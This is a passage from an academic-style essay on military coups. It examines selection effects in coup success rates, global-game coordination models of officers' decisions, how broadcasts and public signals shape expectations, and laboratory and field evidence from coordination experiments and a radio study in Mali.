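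Zhu tries to deal with selection by using a double probit with sample selection, which estimates two equations together. The first gives the chance that a country has a coup attempt in a given year. The second gives the chance of success and uses only the years with an attempt. The correlation between the influences that the two equations leave out is called ρ (rho). If ρ is high, plotters tend to act when unmeasured conditions also favour success, as the selection argument implies. If it is near zero, the unmeasured reasons for attempting a coup have little to do with the chance of success.

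Zhu fitted two versions to 9,606 country-years from 1950 to 2019. The effects in the table are relative to dominant-party regimes, with standard errors in brackets.

| | Using the number of previous coups | Using the time since the last coup |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | 0.898 (0.158) | 0.386 (0.234) |
| Military regime, effect on attempts | 0.631 (0.078) | 0.302 (0.083) |
| Military regime, effect on success | 0.528 (0.153) | 0.205 (0.201) |
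| Personalist regime, effect on attempts | 0.263 (0.071) | 0.091 (0.074) |
| Personalist regime, effect on success | 0.060 (0.153) | −0.187 (0.181) |
| Log likelihood | −1,663.7 | −1,598.7 |

In the first version, a military regime is nearly four times as likely as a dominant-party regime to face an attempt in a given year, a difference of about 7 percentage points. Zhu concludes that plotters act when the odds favour them. The ρ of 0.898 is strong evidence for this if we trust the model. But the second version fits the data considerably better (its log likelihood is 65 points higher) and gives much weaker evidence, because its ρ of 0.386 is uncertain enough that the true value could plausibly be zero. An earlier estimate by Zhu, 0.709, was not statistically significant either.

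The method also needs a variable that affects whether people attempt a coup but not whether they succeed. Zhu uses a country's history of coups, which is questionable because a government that has survived several may have learned how to defeat the next one, and officers may have learned from those coups too. Neither equation includes a measure of how well the plotters prepared, so even a reliable estimate of ρ would show that plotters choose their moments but not whether planning created them.

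Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026) explain similar facts differently in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*. They model coups as a global game, a coordination game in which each person has a slightly different private estimate of the government's strength. The fraction L/(V + L) appears in their model too, but as the chance of success at which someone is undecided about joining. In the model, the decision to start a coup depends only on whether success would benefit the participants, and the government's strength then affects who wins.

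According to a model fitted to the Cline Center's data, a moderately more democratic world would have had about 7% fewer coups, and about 44% of them would still have succeeded. If governments had been weaker, there would have been just as many coups, but more would have succeeded. In one simulation of weaker governments, the number of successes rises from 173 to about 200 out of the same 398 coups.

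Baker and colleagues assume that a government's strength changes the success rate but not the number of attempts, while Capozza's argument implies roughly the opposite. Both accounts can explain why attempts fell while the success rate held steady. Capozza's explanation is that fewer plotters now have the chance of success they require, while Baker and colleagues' is that coups have become less attractive, for reasons that their economic and political variables only partly explain.

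Evidence about governments' defences should help decide between these accounts, but so far it is mixed. Powell (2014), in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*, cites Powell (2012) to argue that setting up forces to rival the regular army makes it harder to coordinate and attempt a coup. That would fit Capozza's account. In one check, Baker and colleagues tested whether measures of this kind affect the number of attempts and detected no effect. However, they also found that such measures were more common where governments were weaker, and they suggest that rulers adopt them because they are in danger. If so, the data could hide a real deterrent effect, because the governments that adopt these measures would have faced more attempts without them.

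### Plotters who misjudge, hurry or meet a sudden chance

The simplest version of the selection argument assumes that plotters know their chances, can wait safely and see their prospects improve gradually. Real plotters often have none of these advantages.

Overconfident plotters act too early. If they require a 50% chance of success before acting but overestimate their prospects by 15 points, they will launch coups with a 35% chance. Even when plotters' estimates are right on average, the coups that go ahead tend to have worse odds than the plotters believe, because those who overestimate their chances act while those who underestimate them wait.

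Fear of arrest lowers the threshold. Suppose plotters who wait have a chance q of being caught, and that being caught is as bad for them as a failed coup. They should then act once p exceeds (1 − q)L/(V + L). With L = V and an 80% risk of arrest, a 10% chance of success is enough. Zhu accepts that plotters who act to save themselves may pay little attention to the odds. His example is Idi Amin, who seized power in Uganda in 1971 while President Obote was trying to remove him from his command. Amin succeeded, but we expect coups launched under such pressure to fail more often than others.

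Sudden opportunities, by contrast, should push the success rate above the threshold at which groups act. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (2014) describes research that separates a country's underlying risk of a coup from the events that trigger one at a particular time. A crisis may raise a group's chance of success from 20% to 70% overnight, well above a threshold of 50%.

These complications can cancel each other out. Each row of the table describes plotters who act with a true chance of 50%.

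| Cost of failure | Risk of arrest if they wait | Why they act | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the gain | None | They need 50% and judge their chances correctly | 50% |
| Three times the gain | None | They need 75% and overestimate their chances by 25 points | 50% |
| Three times the gain | One in three | The risk of arrest lowers the chance they need to 50% | 50% |
| One third of the gain | None | They need 25%, and a crisis lifts their chances from 20% to 50% | 50% |

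Capozza's claim that the success rate measures the ratio of risk to reward holds only in the first row. The actual rate is probably an average over all four kinds of plotter and other kinds too, which doesn't make it a better measure of planning. The weaker claim, that we can't infer the quality of plans from the success rate, still holds despite all of these objections.

Selection hides the effect of planning only to the extent that plotters choose their moments well. If many misjudge their chances or have to hurry, they will go ahead with some badly prepared coups that a patient and accurate plotter would have dropped. Researchers could test whether these coups fail unusually often, as they should if planning matters.

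### Plots that never became attempts

Recorded conspiracies show some of the plots missing from a list of attempts. The data that Baker and colleagues used cover 1950 to 2021 and include 839 country-years with some coup activity, of which 376 had a successful coup. They class 198 of these country-years as conspiratorial, all of which failed. Leaving them out raises the success rate from 45% to 59%.

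Baker and colleagues treat the conspiratorial cases as coups that fewer than a tenth of the potential participants joined. This is doubtful, because most of these cases appear to be plots that the authorities broke up before the plotters acted openly. Such a plot fails by definition, and nobody learned how many officers would have joined it. The 198 failures are therefore poor evidence that coups with few participants fail.

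Overt coup attempts are better evidence about an earlier stage of planning, when plotters have to recruit people without being betrayed. A group that acts openly has already managed this. The success rate for overt attempts leaves out everyone who failed at that step, so it probably makes ordinary plans look better than they are. The size of this effect depends on how many plots were foiled or abandoned. The Cline Center lists about one conspiracy for every three overt attempts, but a government may keep an arrest secret, and a few officers who discuss a coup and then drop the idea leave no record. If the true number were ten times as large, only about 13% of plots would have succeeded in taking power, compared with 41% on the recorded figures. Plots that governments invented have the opposite effect, because they add failures that never happened.

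Even a complete count would not show whether planning matters. In both of the invented worlds, 50 of the 400 groups took power, or one in eight. To tell the worlds apart, a researcher would also need to know how well each group had prepared and what positions its members held.

### Evidence that could separate the two worlds

Police and intelligence files might contain this information, especially where a regime has fallen and its archives have opened. Researchers could use them to compare plots that went ahead with plots that did not. In the first invented world, every careful group launched a coup and no careless group did. In the second, a quarter of each did, and those groups differed from the rest in their positions. A real archive would show a less clear pattern, partly because careless plotters are easier to catch and so more likely to have a file.

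Cases in which a leak or an unexpected transfer forced plotters to act weeks before they were ready would be even more useful. If these plotters won about as often as similarly placed plotters who had time to finish preparing, the missing preparation can't have mattered much. If they nearly always lost, it probably did matter, although a leak may also have warned the government, and researchers would need to separate the two effects. A postponed ceremony or a delayed flight would make a cleaner test because it disrupts the plan without revealing it.

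Changes in punishment would test the selection argument. If a country stopped executing failed plotters, L would fall and plotters should accept worse odds, so there should be more attempts and a lower success rate. Diaries and letters written before a coup could show what chance the plotters thought they had. They would be more reliable than memoirs, since plotters tend to remember their expectations as closer to what happened than they were.

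Some researchers already treat the outcome of a coup attempt as partly a matter of chance. *Political Man on Horseback* (Meyersson 2016) compares countries where coups succeeded with countries where they failed to study how coups affect economic growth. This works best if the two groups had similar prospects beforehand, as they would if all plotters acted at the same threshold. Other statistical methods gave similar results, which is mildly reassuring. But studying planning requires cases in which plotters with similar posts acted with very different amounts of preparation.

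## Theory: how expectations can decide a coup

What counts as good preparation depends on what plotters have to do to win. They need troops and surprise if they must defeat the capital's garrison, but may need much less if they only have to convince other officers that the outcome is settled. Singh compares three models of a coup, and planning serves a different purpose in each.

### Battles, elections and coordination games

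One model treats a coup as a battle, which the stronger or more skilful side wins. Singh associates this model with Luttwak, whose handbook stresses secrecy, speed, good intelligence and tactical skill, according to *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017). Singh objects that soldiers in a coup rarely fight as they would in a war. Both sides belong to the same country and want to rule it without ruining it, so the losing side usually surrenders or runs. Beth Rabinowitz notes in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* that the officers Singh interviewed did not want to sacrifice their soldiers to a lost cause or have them fire on comrades. That would explain why most coups cause few casualties. But low casualties don't refute the battle model, because a garrison that surrenders when outnumbered has still lost to superior force.

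If a coup works like an election, the more popular side wins, whether the voters are the whole public or only the officers. Orbach quotes a historian who called the July 1944 plot against Hitler the last ballot in Nazi Germany, in which only the generals voted. Akcan (2018), in *The Dynamics of Successful and Failed Coup Attempts*, explains that on the election view, a popular government should survive even against a stronger force, and broadcasts matter because they persuade people, whereas on the battle view, controlling communications helps little.

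In Singh's own model, the coordination game, the side that officers expect to win is the one that wins. Force and popularity still matter, but mainly because they change what officers expect.

| Model | Who wins | Main use of a broadcast | What preparation can improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle | The stronger or more skilful side | Very little | Surprise and the use of troops |
| Election | The more popular side | Arguing that the coup is justified | The choice of cause and moment |
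| Coordination game | The side officers expect to win | Making the outcome look settled | What officers believe about each other |

Because force also shapes expectations, the same event can fit more than one model. After the failed coup in Turkey in 2016, Luttwak argued in an Onmanorama column that the plotters had left hostile forces able to intervene and the president free. Singh told On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers' Handbook* that they had failed to look like winners, because a newscaster read their statement and nobody knew who was behind it. Both explanations could be true, because a president who is still free can give orders to loyal troops and can also appear on television to show everyone that the coup has not succeeded.

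The coordination model assumes that officers on both sides care more about avoiding bloodshed within the army than about their own interests and political beliefs, as a reviewer of Singh's book points out in Australian Outlook. If enough of them would rather fight than live under the other side, the outcome again depends on who has more force.

### How making a fact works

Plotters make a fact, in Singh's phrase, by creating doubt about who is in charge and then announcing that they are. In an interview with On the Media, Singh says that such claims are usually premature. But if the commanders of important units believe the claim, they support the plotters and suppress resistance, which makes the claim true. He adds that journalists help the plotters by reporting that "the military" has taken power when, usually, one faction of the military is still struggling with another.

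The claim can work even on officers who doubt it, as long as it changes what they expect others to do. Because a broadcast is common knowledge, a colonel who thinks the claim is false may still expect most other officers to believe it, or to think that most others believe it. Either expectation gives him reason to join.

A model with many officers makes this more precise. Suppose a coup has begun and each officer must choose a side. Officers who join gain b if the coup wins and lose c if it fails. Those who stay loyal lose d if the coup wins, because the new rulers may dismiss or imprison them, and neither gain nor lose anything if it fails. For an officer who thinks that the coup's chance of success is p, joining is worth pb − (1 − p)c on average and staying loyal is worth −pd. Joining is at least as good when

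pb − (1 − p)c ≥ −pd, or p ≥ c/(b + c + d).

With b = 1, c = 3 and d = 0, an officer should join only if the coup seems at least 75% likely to succeed. If the new rulers would also punish loyal officers, so that d = 2, this threshold falls to 50%. If the government then tripled the punishment for failed plotters, to c = 9, the threshold would return to 75%.

The formula leaves out how much an officer likes the government, because one officer among thousands can hardly change the result. If an officer values the government's survival at 10, this adds 10(1 − p) to the value of both joining and staying loyal, so it cancels out. A minority can therefore win against the wishes of most officers. If four fifths of an army prefer the government but everyone puts the coup's chance of success at 60%, then with d = 2 every officer should join.

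The cancellation fails for an officer who can change the result, such as the commander of the only tank regiment in the capital, so that commander's preference does matter. Officers may also care about their own part in what happens. *Media Freedom in the Shadow of a Coup* (Boleslavsky, Shadmehr and Sonin, 2021) allows for this in a model of protest, where people get extra satisfaction from having helped a good ruler and regret having helped a bad one. With c = 3 and d = 2, if shame at joining a coup lowered b from 1 to −1, officers would need a 75% chance of success to join instead of 50%. At b = −2, they would join only if the coup were certain to win. An army with strong enough convictions can therefore resist a coup that an indifferent army would join.

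### Why small private errors leave one outcome

The formula shows what officers should do given their expectations, but not where the expectations come from. Let s be the share of officers the coup needs to win. If everyone knew s exactly and it lay between 0 and 100%, there would be two equilibria, one in which everyone joins and one in which nobody does, as in the game with two officers.

In a global game, officers have slightly different private estimates of s, and this usually leaves one outcome. Each officer joins if their own estimate of s is below some cutoff. The cutoff follows from the position of an officer whose estimate falls exactly on it:

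1. The other officers join if their estimates are lower than this officer's.
2. The officer doesn't know whether their own estimate is unusually high or unusually low. If the errors are small and there is no other useful information, the officer's rank among all the estimates is equally likely to be anywhere from lowest to highest.
3. The share of officers who join is therefore equally likely, in this officer's view, to be anything from 0 to 100%, and the chance that it is at least s is 1 − s.
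4. An officer on the cutoff must be undecided, so 1 − s = c/(b + c + d). The coup therefore succeeds if s is below (b + d)/(b + c + d).

With b = 1 and c = 3, this limit is one quarter when d = 0 and one half when d = 2.

| Share of officers the coup needs | Chance of success as seen by an officer on the cutoff | Outcome if d = 0 | Outcome if d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | Succeeds | Succeeds |
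| 25% | 75% | On the edge | Succeeds |
| 40% | 60% | Fails | Succeeds |
| 50% | 50% | Fails | On the edge |
| 70% | 30% | Fails | Fails |

Morris and Shin's *Global Games* calls the beliefs in the third step "diffuse" and describes the equilibrium as dominance solvable, which means that players can find it by ruling out choices that would be foolish whatever the others did. Suppose d = 2. Officers who think the coup needs more than 100% of the army will stay loyal. An officer who thinks it needs 99% can count only on those with lower estimates, which gives the coup at most a 1% chance, so this officer stays loyal too. The same reasoning rules out joining at 98%, 97% and so on, down to 50%. Similarly, officers who think the coup will win without any help should join, so an officer who thinks it needs 1% should join too, and this chain also stops at 50%.

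Soldiers may not reason through dozens of such steps in the middle of the night, which is one reason to look at experiments. The result also depends on the private errors being small but not zero. When they are very small, nearly all officers join a coup that needs 49% of them, but almost none join if it needs 51%. Baker and colleagues get the same all-or-nothing result in the simplest version of their model, but in their data, 11 of the 82 country-years in which a coup appeared to have broad support ended in failure. This should not happen if everyone can judge the outcome and joins only winners.

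Some of what we know about purges fits into the formula. Fear of the winners, which is central to Capozza's model, raises d, so a coup can succeed with less initial strength. If officers expect the new rulers to turn on their own helpers, b falls and a coup needs more initial strength.

### What a public signal changes

An officer with only a private estimate of a coup's strength has to guess what the other officers think. A public signal, such as a broadcast that the whole army hears, gives officers information about the coup's strength and also lets them know what the others have heard, so they give it more weight than its information alone would justify. *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat*, by Casper and Tyson (2014), finds this effect in a model where elites watch a protest and then decide whether to move against the leader. Elites "overreact" to the protest because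 they know that other elites can see it too.

A precise enough public signal can also bring back the two equilibria that private errors had removed. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a paper on why mass discontent so rarely becomes revolt, describes this effect as out of proportion to the signal's information. Baker and colleagues' model is certain to have one outcome only if the typical private error is less than about 2.5 times the square of the typical public error. If the typical public error about s falls from 20 percentage points to 10, the limit on private error falls from 10 points to 2.5. Better public information can thus make a coup harder to predict, because officers rely on a shared signal instead of their own judgement and the result depends on how they expect each other to react to it.

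Baker and colleagues estimate that real coups fall in the region where the model has a single outcome. Their typical estimate of the errors is 1.75, below that region's limit of about 2.51. This is weak evidence about any particular coup, because they inferred the size of the errors from rough descriptions of how many people took part and assumed the errors were within the limit when they fitted the model.

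It is unclear whether newer media produce public signals. Singh told On the Media that Twitter spreads information well but privately, so it may not create common knowledge. *Crisis without Collapse* makes a similar argument about personalised feeds, in which people see different things and can't tell what others have seen. If this is right, such media make it harder for plotters to make their success look like an established fact, but also harder for a government to show everyone at once that a coup has failed.

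### Credible claims and government replies

Plotters want people to think they have won whether or not they have, so officers should discount what they say. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 40% chance that the coup has enough support to win. If weak plotters would announce victory as readily as strong ones, the announcement should leave the officer's estimate at 40%.

A signal is more credible if weak plotters are less willing or less able to send it. Singh gives On the Media the example of a general who appears on television under his own name. People assume that he would take the risk only if he expected to succeed. Suppose strong plotters always do this and weak plotters do it a quarter of the time. The officer's estimate should then rise from 40% to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25), or 73%. That is enough for an officer who needs a 50% chance, but just short of enough for one who needs 75%.

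Governments can send signals too. During Spain's attempted coup in 1981, King Juan Carlos opposed it on television, wearing his uniform and medals, and Singh credits that broadcast with defeating the coup. In the example above, suppose the ruler appears on television in one tenth of coups that have enough support to win and in half of those that don't. An officer who had become 73% confident that the coup had enough support should drop to 35%, lower than before the general spoke. The order of the two broadcasts wouldn't change a perfectly rational officer's final estimate. But an officer who joined the coup at 73% may find it hard to return to the government's side, so the ruler's broadcast can be useless if it comes an hour late.

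Lukyanov and Makhmudova (2025), in *Public Communication in Regime Change games*, model a contest in which the regime and an opposition leader both know how strong the regime is and can both spend money to change what citizens believe. A regime that is about to collapse does best to save its money, while the opposition keeps sending messages. The opposition sends more when it has more to gain and when citizens' own information is more precise, and less when citizens have more to lose by joining an attack. The model assumes that citizens take what they hear at face value. If they understood the contest, they might treat the regime's silence as a sign that it was about to fall, which would give even a doomed regime a reason to speak.

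Whether people find a message credible also depends on what they already believe. Orbach argues that officers on both sides of the 1944 plot thought soldiers would not follow it while Hitler lived, so once they knew he had survived, they no longer believed assurances that the whole army had joined. Rabinowitz raises a related objection in The Strategy Bridge, suggesting that a convincing message, or even access to a transmitter, may depend on people already regarding the government as illegitimate. If so, the signal partly reflects existing popularity, which brings the coordination model somewhat closer to the election model.

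### Protest, media freedom and past coups

Protests can help plotters coordinate when they have no broadcast of their own. In Casper and Tyson's model, a protest combines what many citizens know about the leader into one event that the elite can watch. This signal should work better where the press can report it freely. They tested this on actual protests and coups and found that protests had a stronger effect on coups in countries with free media.

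A free press can also protect a ruler. In the model by Boleslavsky and colleagues, the ruler is either good or bad, the press sometimes reveals which, and an officer then decides whether to attempt a coup. Citizens who think the ruler was good may protest to restore him. The chance that enough of them protest depends partly on 1 − s, where s is now the share of citizens needed to reverse the coup. The same term appears in the officers' game for the same reason.

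Suppose the protest needs 40% of citizens to succeed, and the most a citizen can gain by helping to restore a good ruler is 80% of the most he could lose by protesting. If the press has shown that the ruler is good, a coup fails with probability (1 − 0.4) × 0.8, or 48%. If citizens have no report and think there is a 75% chance that he is good, the fear of restoring a bad ruler partly offsets the hope of restoring a good one, and the coup fails only 24% of the time. An officer who requires a 60% chance of success would attempt a coup only in the second case, where the chance is 76% rather than 52%. A ruler in this position may therefore gain from letting the press report, even though bad news could bring out protesters against him. Boleslavsky and colleagues contrast this with the fall of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, which the Soviet public learned about only after it was over.

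A coup attempt can itself be a signal. When the officer knows more about the ruler than citizens do, citizens take a coup as evidence that the ruler was bad and become less willing to defend him. The officer can exploit this by sometimes bluffing and deposing a good ruler. People who have not picked a side might also take an attempt as evidence that the plotters are strong. If plotters usually wait until their odds look reasonable, an attempt suggests that they thought their odds were reasonable. This also helps overconfident plotters, at least until people learn who they are.

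Everyone also learns from a past coup at the same time. *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* (Little 2017) models officers who want to join a coup only if others will. Once a regime has survived an attempt, it is common knowledge that the regime is fairly strong. Officers may then stay loyal no matter how unhappy they become, because each expects the others to stay loyal too. The model also has equilibria in which later coups occur, so it does not predict that such regimes are safe. It helps explain why new regimes are especially vulnerable, since they have not yet shown that they can survive. This fits the coup trap reasonably well, because a successful coup installs a new and untested government.

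Rabinowitz doubts that officers learn so much from earlier failures. She writes in The Strategy Bridge that they can blame those failures on the plotters' incompetence and still follow a new leader they respect.

### What the theory implies for planning

In the coordination model, plotters need to bring expectations past a threshold, after which other people do most of what the coup still requires. The plotters can therefore succeed without beating every unit that might oppose them. Suppose again that a coup succeeds if it needs less than half of the officers, and that better preparation lowers the share it needs. Plotters can only estimate that share. The table gives their chance of success if their estimates have a typical error of 10 or 25 percentage points, assuming normally distributed errors.

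| Estimated share of officers needed | Chance of success, error of 10 points | Chance of success, error of 25 points |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2% | 21% |
| 60% | 16% | 34% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 84% | 66% |
| 30% | 98% | 79% |
| 20% | Over 99% | 88% |

With the smaller error, most of the gain comes in the middle of the range. Lowering the share from 60% to 40% adds 68 percentage points to the chance of success, while lowering it from 30% to 20% adds about two. Plotters in this case need an adequate plan but would gain little by making it near-optimal. With the larger error, each improvement helps by a similar, moderate amount, and luck matters more.

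But small changes in the share needed matter most when a coup has even odds. Lowering that share from 50% to 45% raises the chance of success to 69% in one column and 58% in the other. If many real attempts begin near even odds, as the selection argument suggests, modestly better plans could have changed a good number of outcomes. An overall success rate of one half could also come from a mixture of near-certain winners and near-certain losers, in which case slightly better plans would have changed almost nothing.

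Early events can matter even more when officers watch each other before acting. In an example adapted from the sociologist Mark Granovetter, ten units might join a coup. The first joins unconditionally, the second joins once one other unit has, the third once two have, and so on, until all ten have joined. If the second unit's commander is slightly more cautious and waits for two others, the coup stops at one unit, even though the army as a whole is almost as willing as before. Outsiders would not have noticed the difference in advance. Plotters might have discovered the problem through care or avoided it by luck.

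People therefore draw opposite lessons from the same theory. Bangkok Post's *Turkey unlikely victim of unlikely coup* treats coordination theory as a list of required steps, and says that plotters who skip one will almost certainly fail. A plan of this kind is fragile because every part has to work. But the model does not require a fixed list of steps. If a respected general's public support can make up for a poor broadcast, one good signal may be enough. The example of the two television appearances suggests that favourable signals can replace one another, but that a single strong contradiction can undo several of them, and the plotters may be unable to prevent it.

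Predicting what officers will believe could take real skill. Orbach argues that when neither side can silence the other, the better persuader has the advantage, and that coups then resemble election campaigns more than Singh allows. Ordinary information about public opinion may not help much. The Good Authority reviewer of Singh's book once argued that a coup in Lesotho was unlikely because surveys showed that most people there rejected military rule, but later accepted that this was a mistake. Anderson (2016) argues in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups* that game theory has to start from knowledge of the society, because a country used to bloodless coups is very different from one where a coup is an utter break with legitimacy.

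Predicting what officers will do is still easier than finding the best possible plan. Officers have little time and poor information, so they act on rough guesses, and plotters only have to anticipate those guesses well enough to get past the threshold. Someone who has served with the same colleagues for twenty years may know them well enough to do this without much calculation. That knowledge comes largely from the plotter's position, so a stranger with an equally good plan might lack it.

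## Experiments on coordination and on captured broadcasters

Researchers can't run randomized experiments on coups, but they can test parts of the theory. In the laboratory, they have had people play games with the same structure as the officers' choice and compared their behaviour with the global-game prediction that people join once their private estimates pass a cutoff. In Mali, two political scientists happened to hand out radios shortly before a coup, which let them study how broadcasts affected civilians after the coup.

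### Students deciding whether to attack

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2002), in *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture*, tested the theory on 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona. The game was meant to model currency traders, who can force a devaluation if enough of them sell, but it could equally describe officers, who can bring down a government if enough of them join a coup. The students heard neither story and chose between options A and B.

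Students in groups of 15 chose between two options. Option A gave a fixed 20 or 50 points. Option B gave Y points, a random number from 10 to 90, if enough of the group chose it, and nothing otherwise. B needed fewer students when Y was high, so a high Y resembles a weak government. In the harder of two versions, B needed ten students when Y was 40, nine when it was 44 and six when it was 56. In 13 sessions everyone saw Y, and in the other 12 each student saw only a private number within 10 points of Y. Each student made 160 choices, and after every ten they learned what Y had been and how many had chosen B.

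When A pays 20 in the harder version, the theory predicts a threshold of 44 for Y. It assumes that an undecided student thinks any number of the other 14 players, from none to all, is equally likely to choose B. When Y is 44, B succeeds only if at least eight of them choose it. Seven of the 15 possible numbers are high enough, so the chance of success is 47%, and 47% of 44 is slightly more than the safe 20. Just below 44, success takes nine others, so the chance falls to 40% and A becomes the better choice.

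Most students used thresholds, choosing A below some value and B above it. Among those new to the game, about 72% used a threshold in the first round and 92% did over the whole session. The table compares the average thresholds in the last four rounds of each treatment with the global-game predictions.

| Safe payment | Version | Public information: predicted | Public information: observed | Private information: predicted | Private information: observed |
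|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Easier | 33.3 | 26.3 | 32.4 | 29.8 |
| 20 | Harder | 44.0 | 37.8 | 41.8 | 42.0 |
| 50 | Easier | 60.0 | 53.0 | 61.0 | 55.2 |
| 50 | Harder | 64.0 | 52.6 | 66.0 | 57.0 |

In seven of the eight comparisons, the students took the risk at a lower Y than the theory predicts, and in the eighth they matched the prediction almost exactly. The largest gap was in the harder version with public information and a safe payment of 50. In that case, the theory predicts that students wait until four players are enough for success, but the typical group succeeded when it needed seven. The theory better predicted the direction of change, since students generally waited for a higher Y when the safe payment was larger or B needed more players.

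Players with public information chose as if they believed that each of the others would choose B with a probability of about two thirds. Heinemann and colleagues picked this figure because it best fitted their results, so it needs to be tested on new data. If officers behave similarly, they join a coup a little more readily than the theory implies, and plotters could predict their choices without elaborate calculation.

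### Differences between groups

Predicting what a particular group would do was harder. Nine groups of newcomers played the harder version with public information and a safe payment of 20. Judging by each group's results, when Y was 44, six would have succeeded, two would have failed and one could have done either. The groups had the same rules and payoffs and similar members, so their results probably differed because of what the members had learned to expect of each other.

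These expectations formed quickly and then hardly changed. In 24 of 26 treatments with public information, the group's threshold for success was the same in the first round and the last. Earlier experience also affected behavior in a new game. When the safe payment was 20, groups that had already played with a safe payment of 50 had thresholds about five points lower than groups that had not. Heinemann and colleagues suggest that the experienced groups trusted their ability to coordinate more because they had already seen coordination succeed at values of Y close to the safe payment. This resembles the explanation of the coup trap in which soldiers learn from successful coups, though the students repeated a game within two hours and soldiers may wait years between coups.

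No group settled on a threshold that needed more than 12 of its 15 members. Heinemann and colleagues compare this with earlier experiments by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, where the best outcome required every member to cooperate. Pairs achieved this, but groups of 14 to 16 always fell back on the safest choice. A plan that needs everyone's support therefore seems much more likely to fail than one that needs two thirds.

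### Public and private information

Public information made attacks slightly more likely. It lowered the threshold for a successful attack by about 2.5 points, which raised the chance of success for a randomly drawn Y by about three percentage points. It also helped players coordinate. Players with private information continued to regret about one choice in ten, mainly because their signals were inaccurate.

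The experiment gives little support to the theoretical worry that public information can bring back two equilibria and so make the outcome harder to predict. Thresholds varied about as much between groups with private information as between groups with public information. *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004), the published version of the study, concludes that the two conditions were about equally predictable.

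Helland, Iachan and colleagues tested the effect of less accurate private information in *Information quality and regime change*. They recruited 160 students in Norway between 2016 and 2017 and had them play the harder version in groups of ten, with a safe payment of 20. The private signals were within 10 points of Y in eight groups and within 20 points in the other eight.

In the first round, the students were more cautious when their signals were noisier. Their average threshold was 42.8 with the noisier signals and 37.1 with the more accurate ones. In theory, noisier signals should make players of this game bolder, lowering the threshold from 41.4 to 37.8. A successful attack earns more when Y is high, while a failed one always loses 20 points, so greater uncertainty about Y makes the gamble more attractive.

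This result is only suggestive, because there were just eight groups on each side. A one-sided test gives a p-value of 8%, so a difference at least this large would appear about 8% of the time if noise had no effect. The thresholds also moved closer together as the students gained experience. But the reversal may well be real, since Helland and colleagues report that Szkup and Trevino found the same one in a two-player game. First-round behaviour also seems a better guide to coups than later behaviour, since few officers get to practise with feedback.

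Helland and colleagues explain the reversal with level-k thinking, in which people reason only a few steps ahead. A level-1 player expects others to attack without much thought, a level-2 player expects others to be level-1 players, and so on. Noisy signals make the others harder to predict, so a player who was counting on them to attack has less reason to join. In the fitted model, 78% of players think one or two steps ahead and 22% behave as the full theory requires.

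These shares deserve little weight. The researchers had to assume that the students disliked risk, and without that assumption the share who follow the full theory rises to 71%. The model also attributes 94% of choices to an error process, in which people are more likely to choose the better option but not certain to. The finding that people grew more cautious is better supported than the explanation for it.

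Officers also stand to gain different amounts from a coup, unlike the students in these games. A general may gain a ministry while a captain gains nothing. Heinemann (2024), in *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games*, reports that the global-game prediction gets a high proportion of choices right when all players face the same payoffs. When payoffs differed, a simpler rule predicted individual choices better. Under this rule, people treat every possible share of joiners as equally likely and choose the option with the highest expected payoff. The two methods give the same answer when payoffs are identical, so earlier experiments could not tell them apart. The result is a reason to distrust exact predictions about a mixed group of officers, but it also suggests that plotters would be dealing with people who reason fairly simply.

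### How far the games resemble a coup

In the game, choosing A was always safe, whereas an officer who stays loyal may lose everything if the coup wins. This difference matters most for the finding that poor information makes people cautious. Caution in the game means leaving the status quo alone, but an officer facing a coup has no safe option, so confusion might help whichever side seems to be ahead.

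The experimenters also gave everyone true public information, the real value of Y, while plotters who announce victory on the radio often exaggerate. The games therefore show that shared knowledge changes choices, but they don't test whether people believe a doubtful claim or act on it because they expect others to believe it.

The students in Frankfurt earned between 17 and 22 euros on average. They sat in random seats, could not talk and chose at the same time. Officers deciding whether to join a coup may be risking execution, and they often know each other and can watch which units move first. Fear would presumably make them demand better odds before joining. Knowing each other well could make coordination easier, but it could also mean they know which colleagues would never join. The experiments don't measure the size of these effects, so the thresholds themselves can't be applied to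 a real coup.

### The same model applied to real coups

Baker and colleagues fitted their global game to actual coups, in which the stakes were real but nobody could observe what the participants believed. Coups succeeded in 87% of the country-years they classed as having broad support, compared with 55% of the 559 in the middle category, which were neither classed as having broad support nor labeled conspiracies. The difference fits the idea that support decides coups but doesn't establish it, because people join a coup that is already winning, and a coup that has just won is more likely to be recorded as popular.

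In one simulation, Baker and colleagues gave potential participants more reliable private information. This barely changed the number of successful coups, which rose from 173 to about 173.4 out of 398, but it reduced the number of cases in which many people joined a losing side from three to about one.

Three cases are too few to support much of a conclusion, and the estimated effect of reliable information was only weakly significant. The model also assumes that people play the equilibrium strategies from which the students departed. The simulation improved people's private information and left public information unchanged, so it does not test the value of a broadcast. Its results are compatible with Singh's view that a well-judged announcement can change the outcome of a particular coup, but they do not support the idea that better-informed officers would make coups fail more often.

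### Radios in Mali

The experiment in Mali began as a study of elections. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Giving Voice to the Voiceless in Rural Mali*, Jaimie Bleck and Kristin Michelitch wanted to know whether radio would help women and low-status men form their own political opinions. Village chiefs and imams controlled much of the political information that reached these groups and could influence how they voted.

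In January 2012 Bleck and Michelitch began work in ten villages. Women and low-status men received solar-powered radios in half of the villages and flashlights in the other half, so both sets got a useful gift and differed mainly in their access to broadcasts. Two months later soldiers overthrew the elected government and took over the state broadcaster. The elections never took place, and rebels seized the north of the country up to the edge of the study area. The researchers returned that summer for two more rounds of research, including a survey of more than 600 people, and analysed what the radio stations had been broadcasting.

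Their preliminary results, from 2013, show that people with radios learned new information, passed it on and formed more substantive political opinions. Women became less likely to adopt the views of local elites automatically, while men became less decisive in their opinions. Radio also seemed to strengthen national identity relative to ethnic identity. That might help new rulers who present themselves as defenders of the nation, but people can identify more strongly as Malian without supporting military rule. The results do not include an effect on support for the junta.

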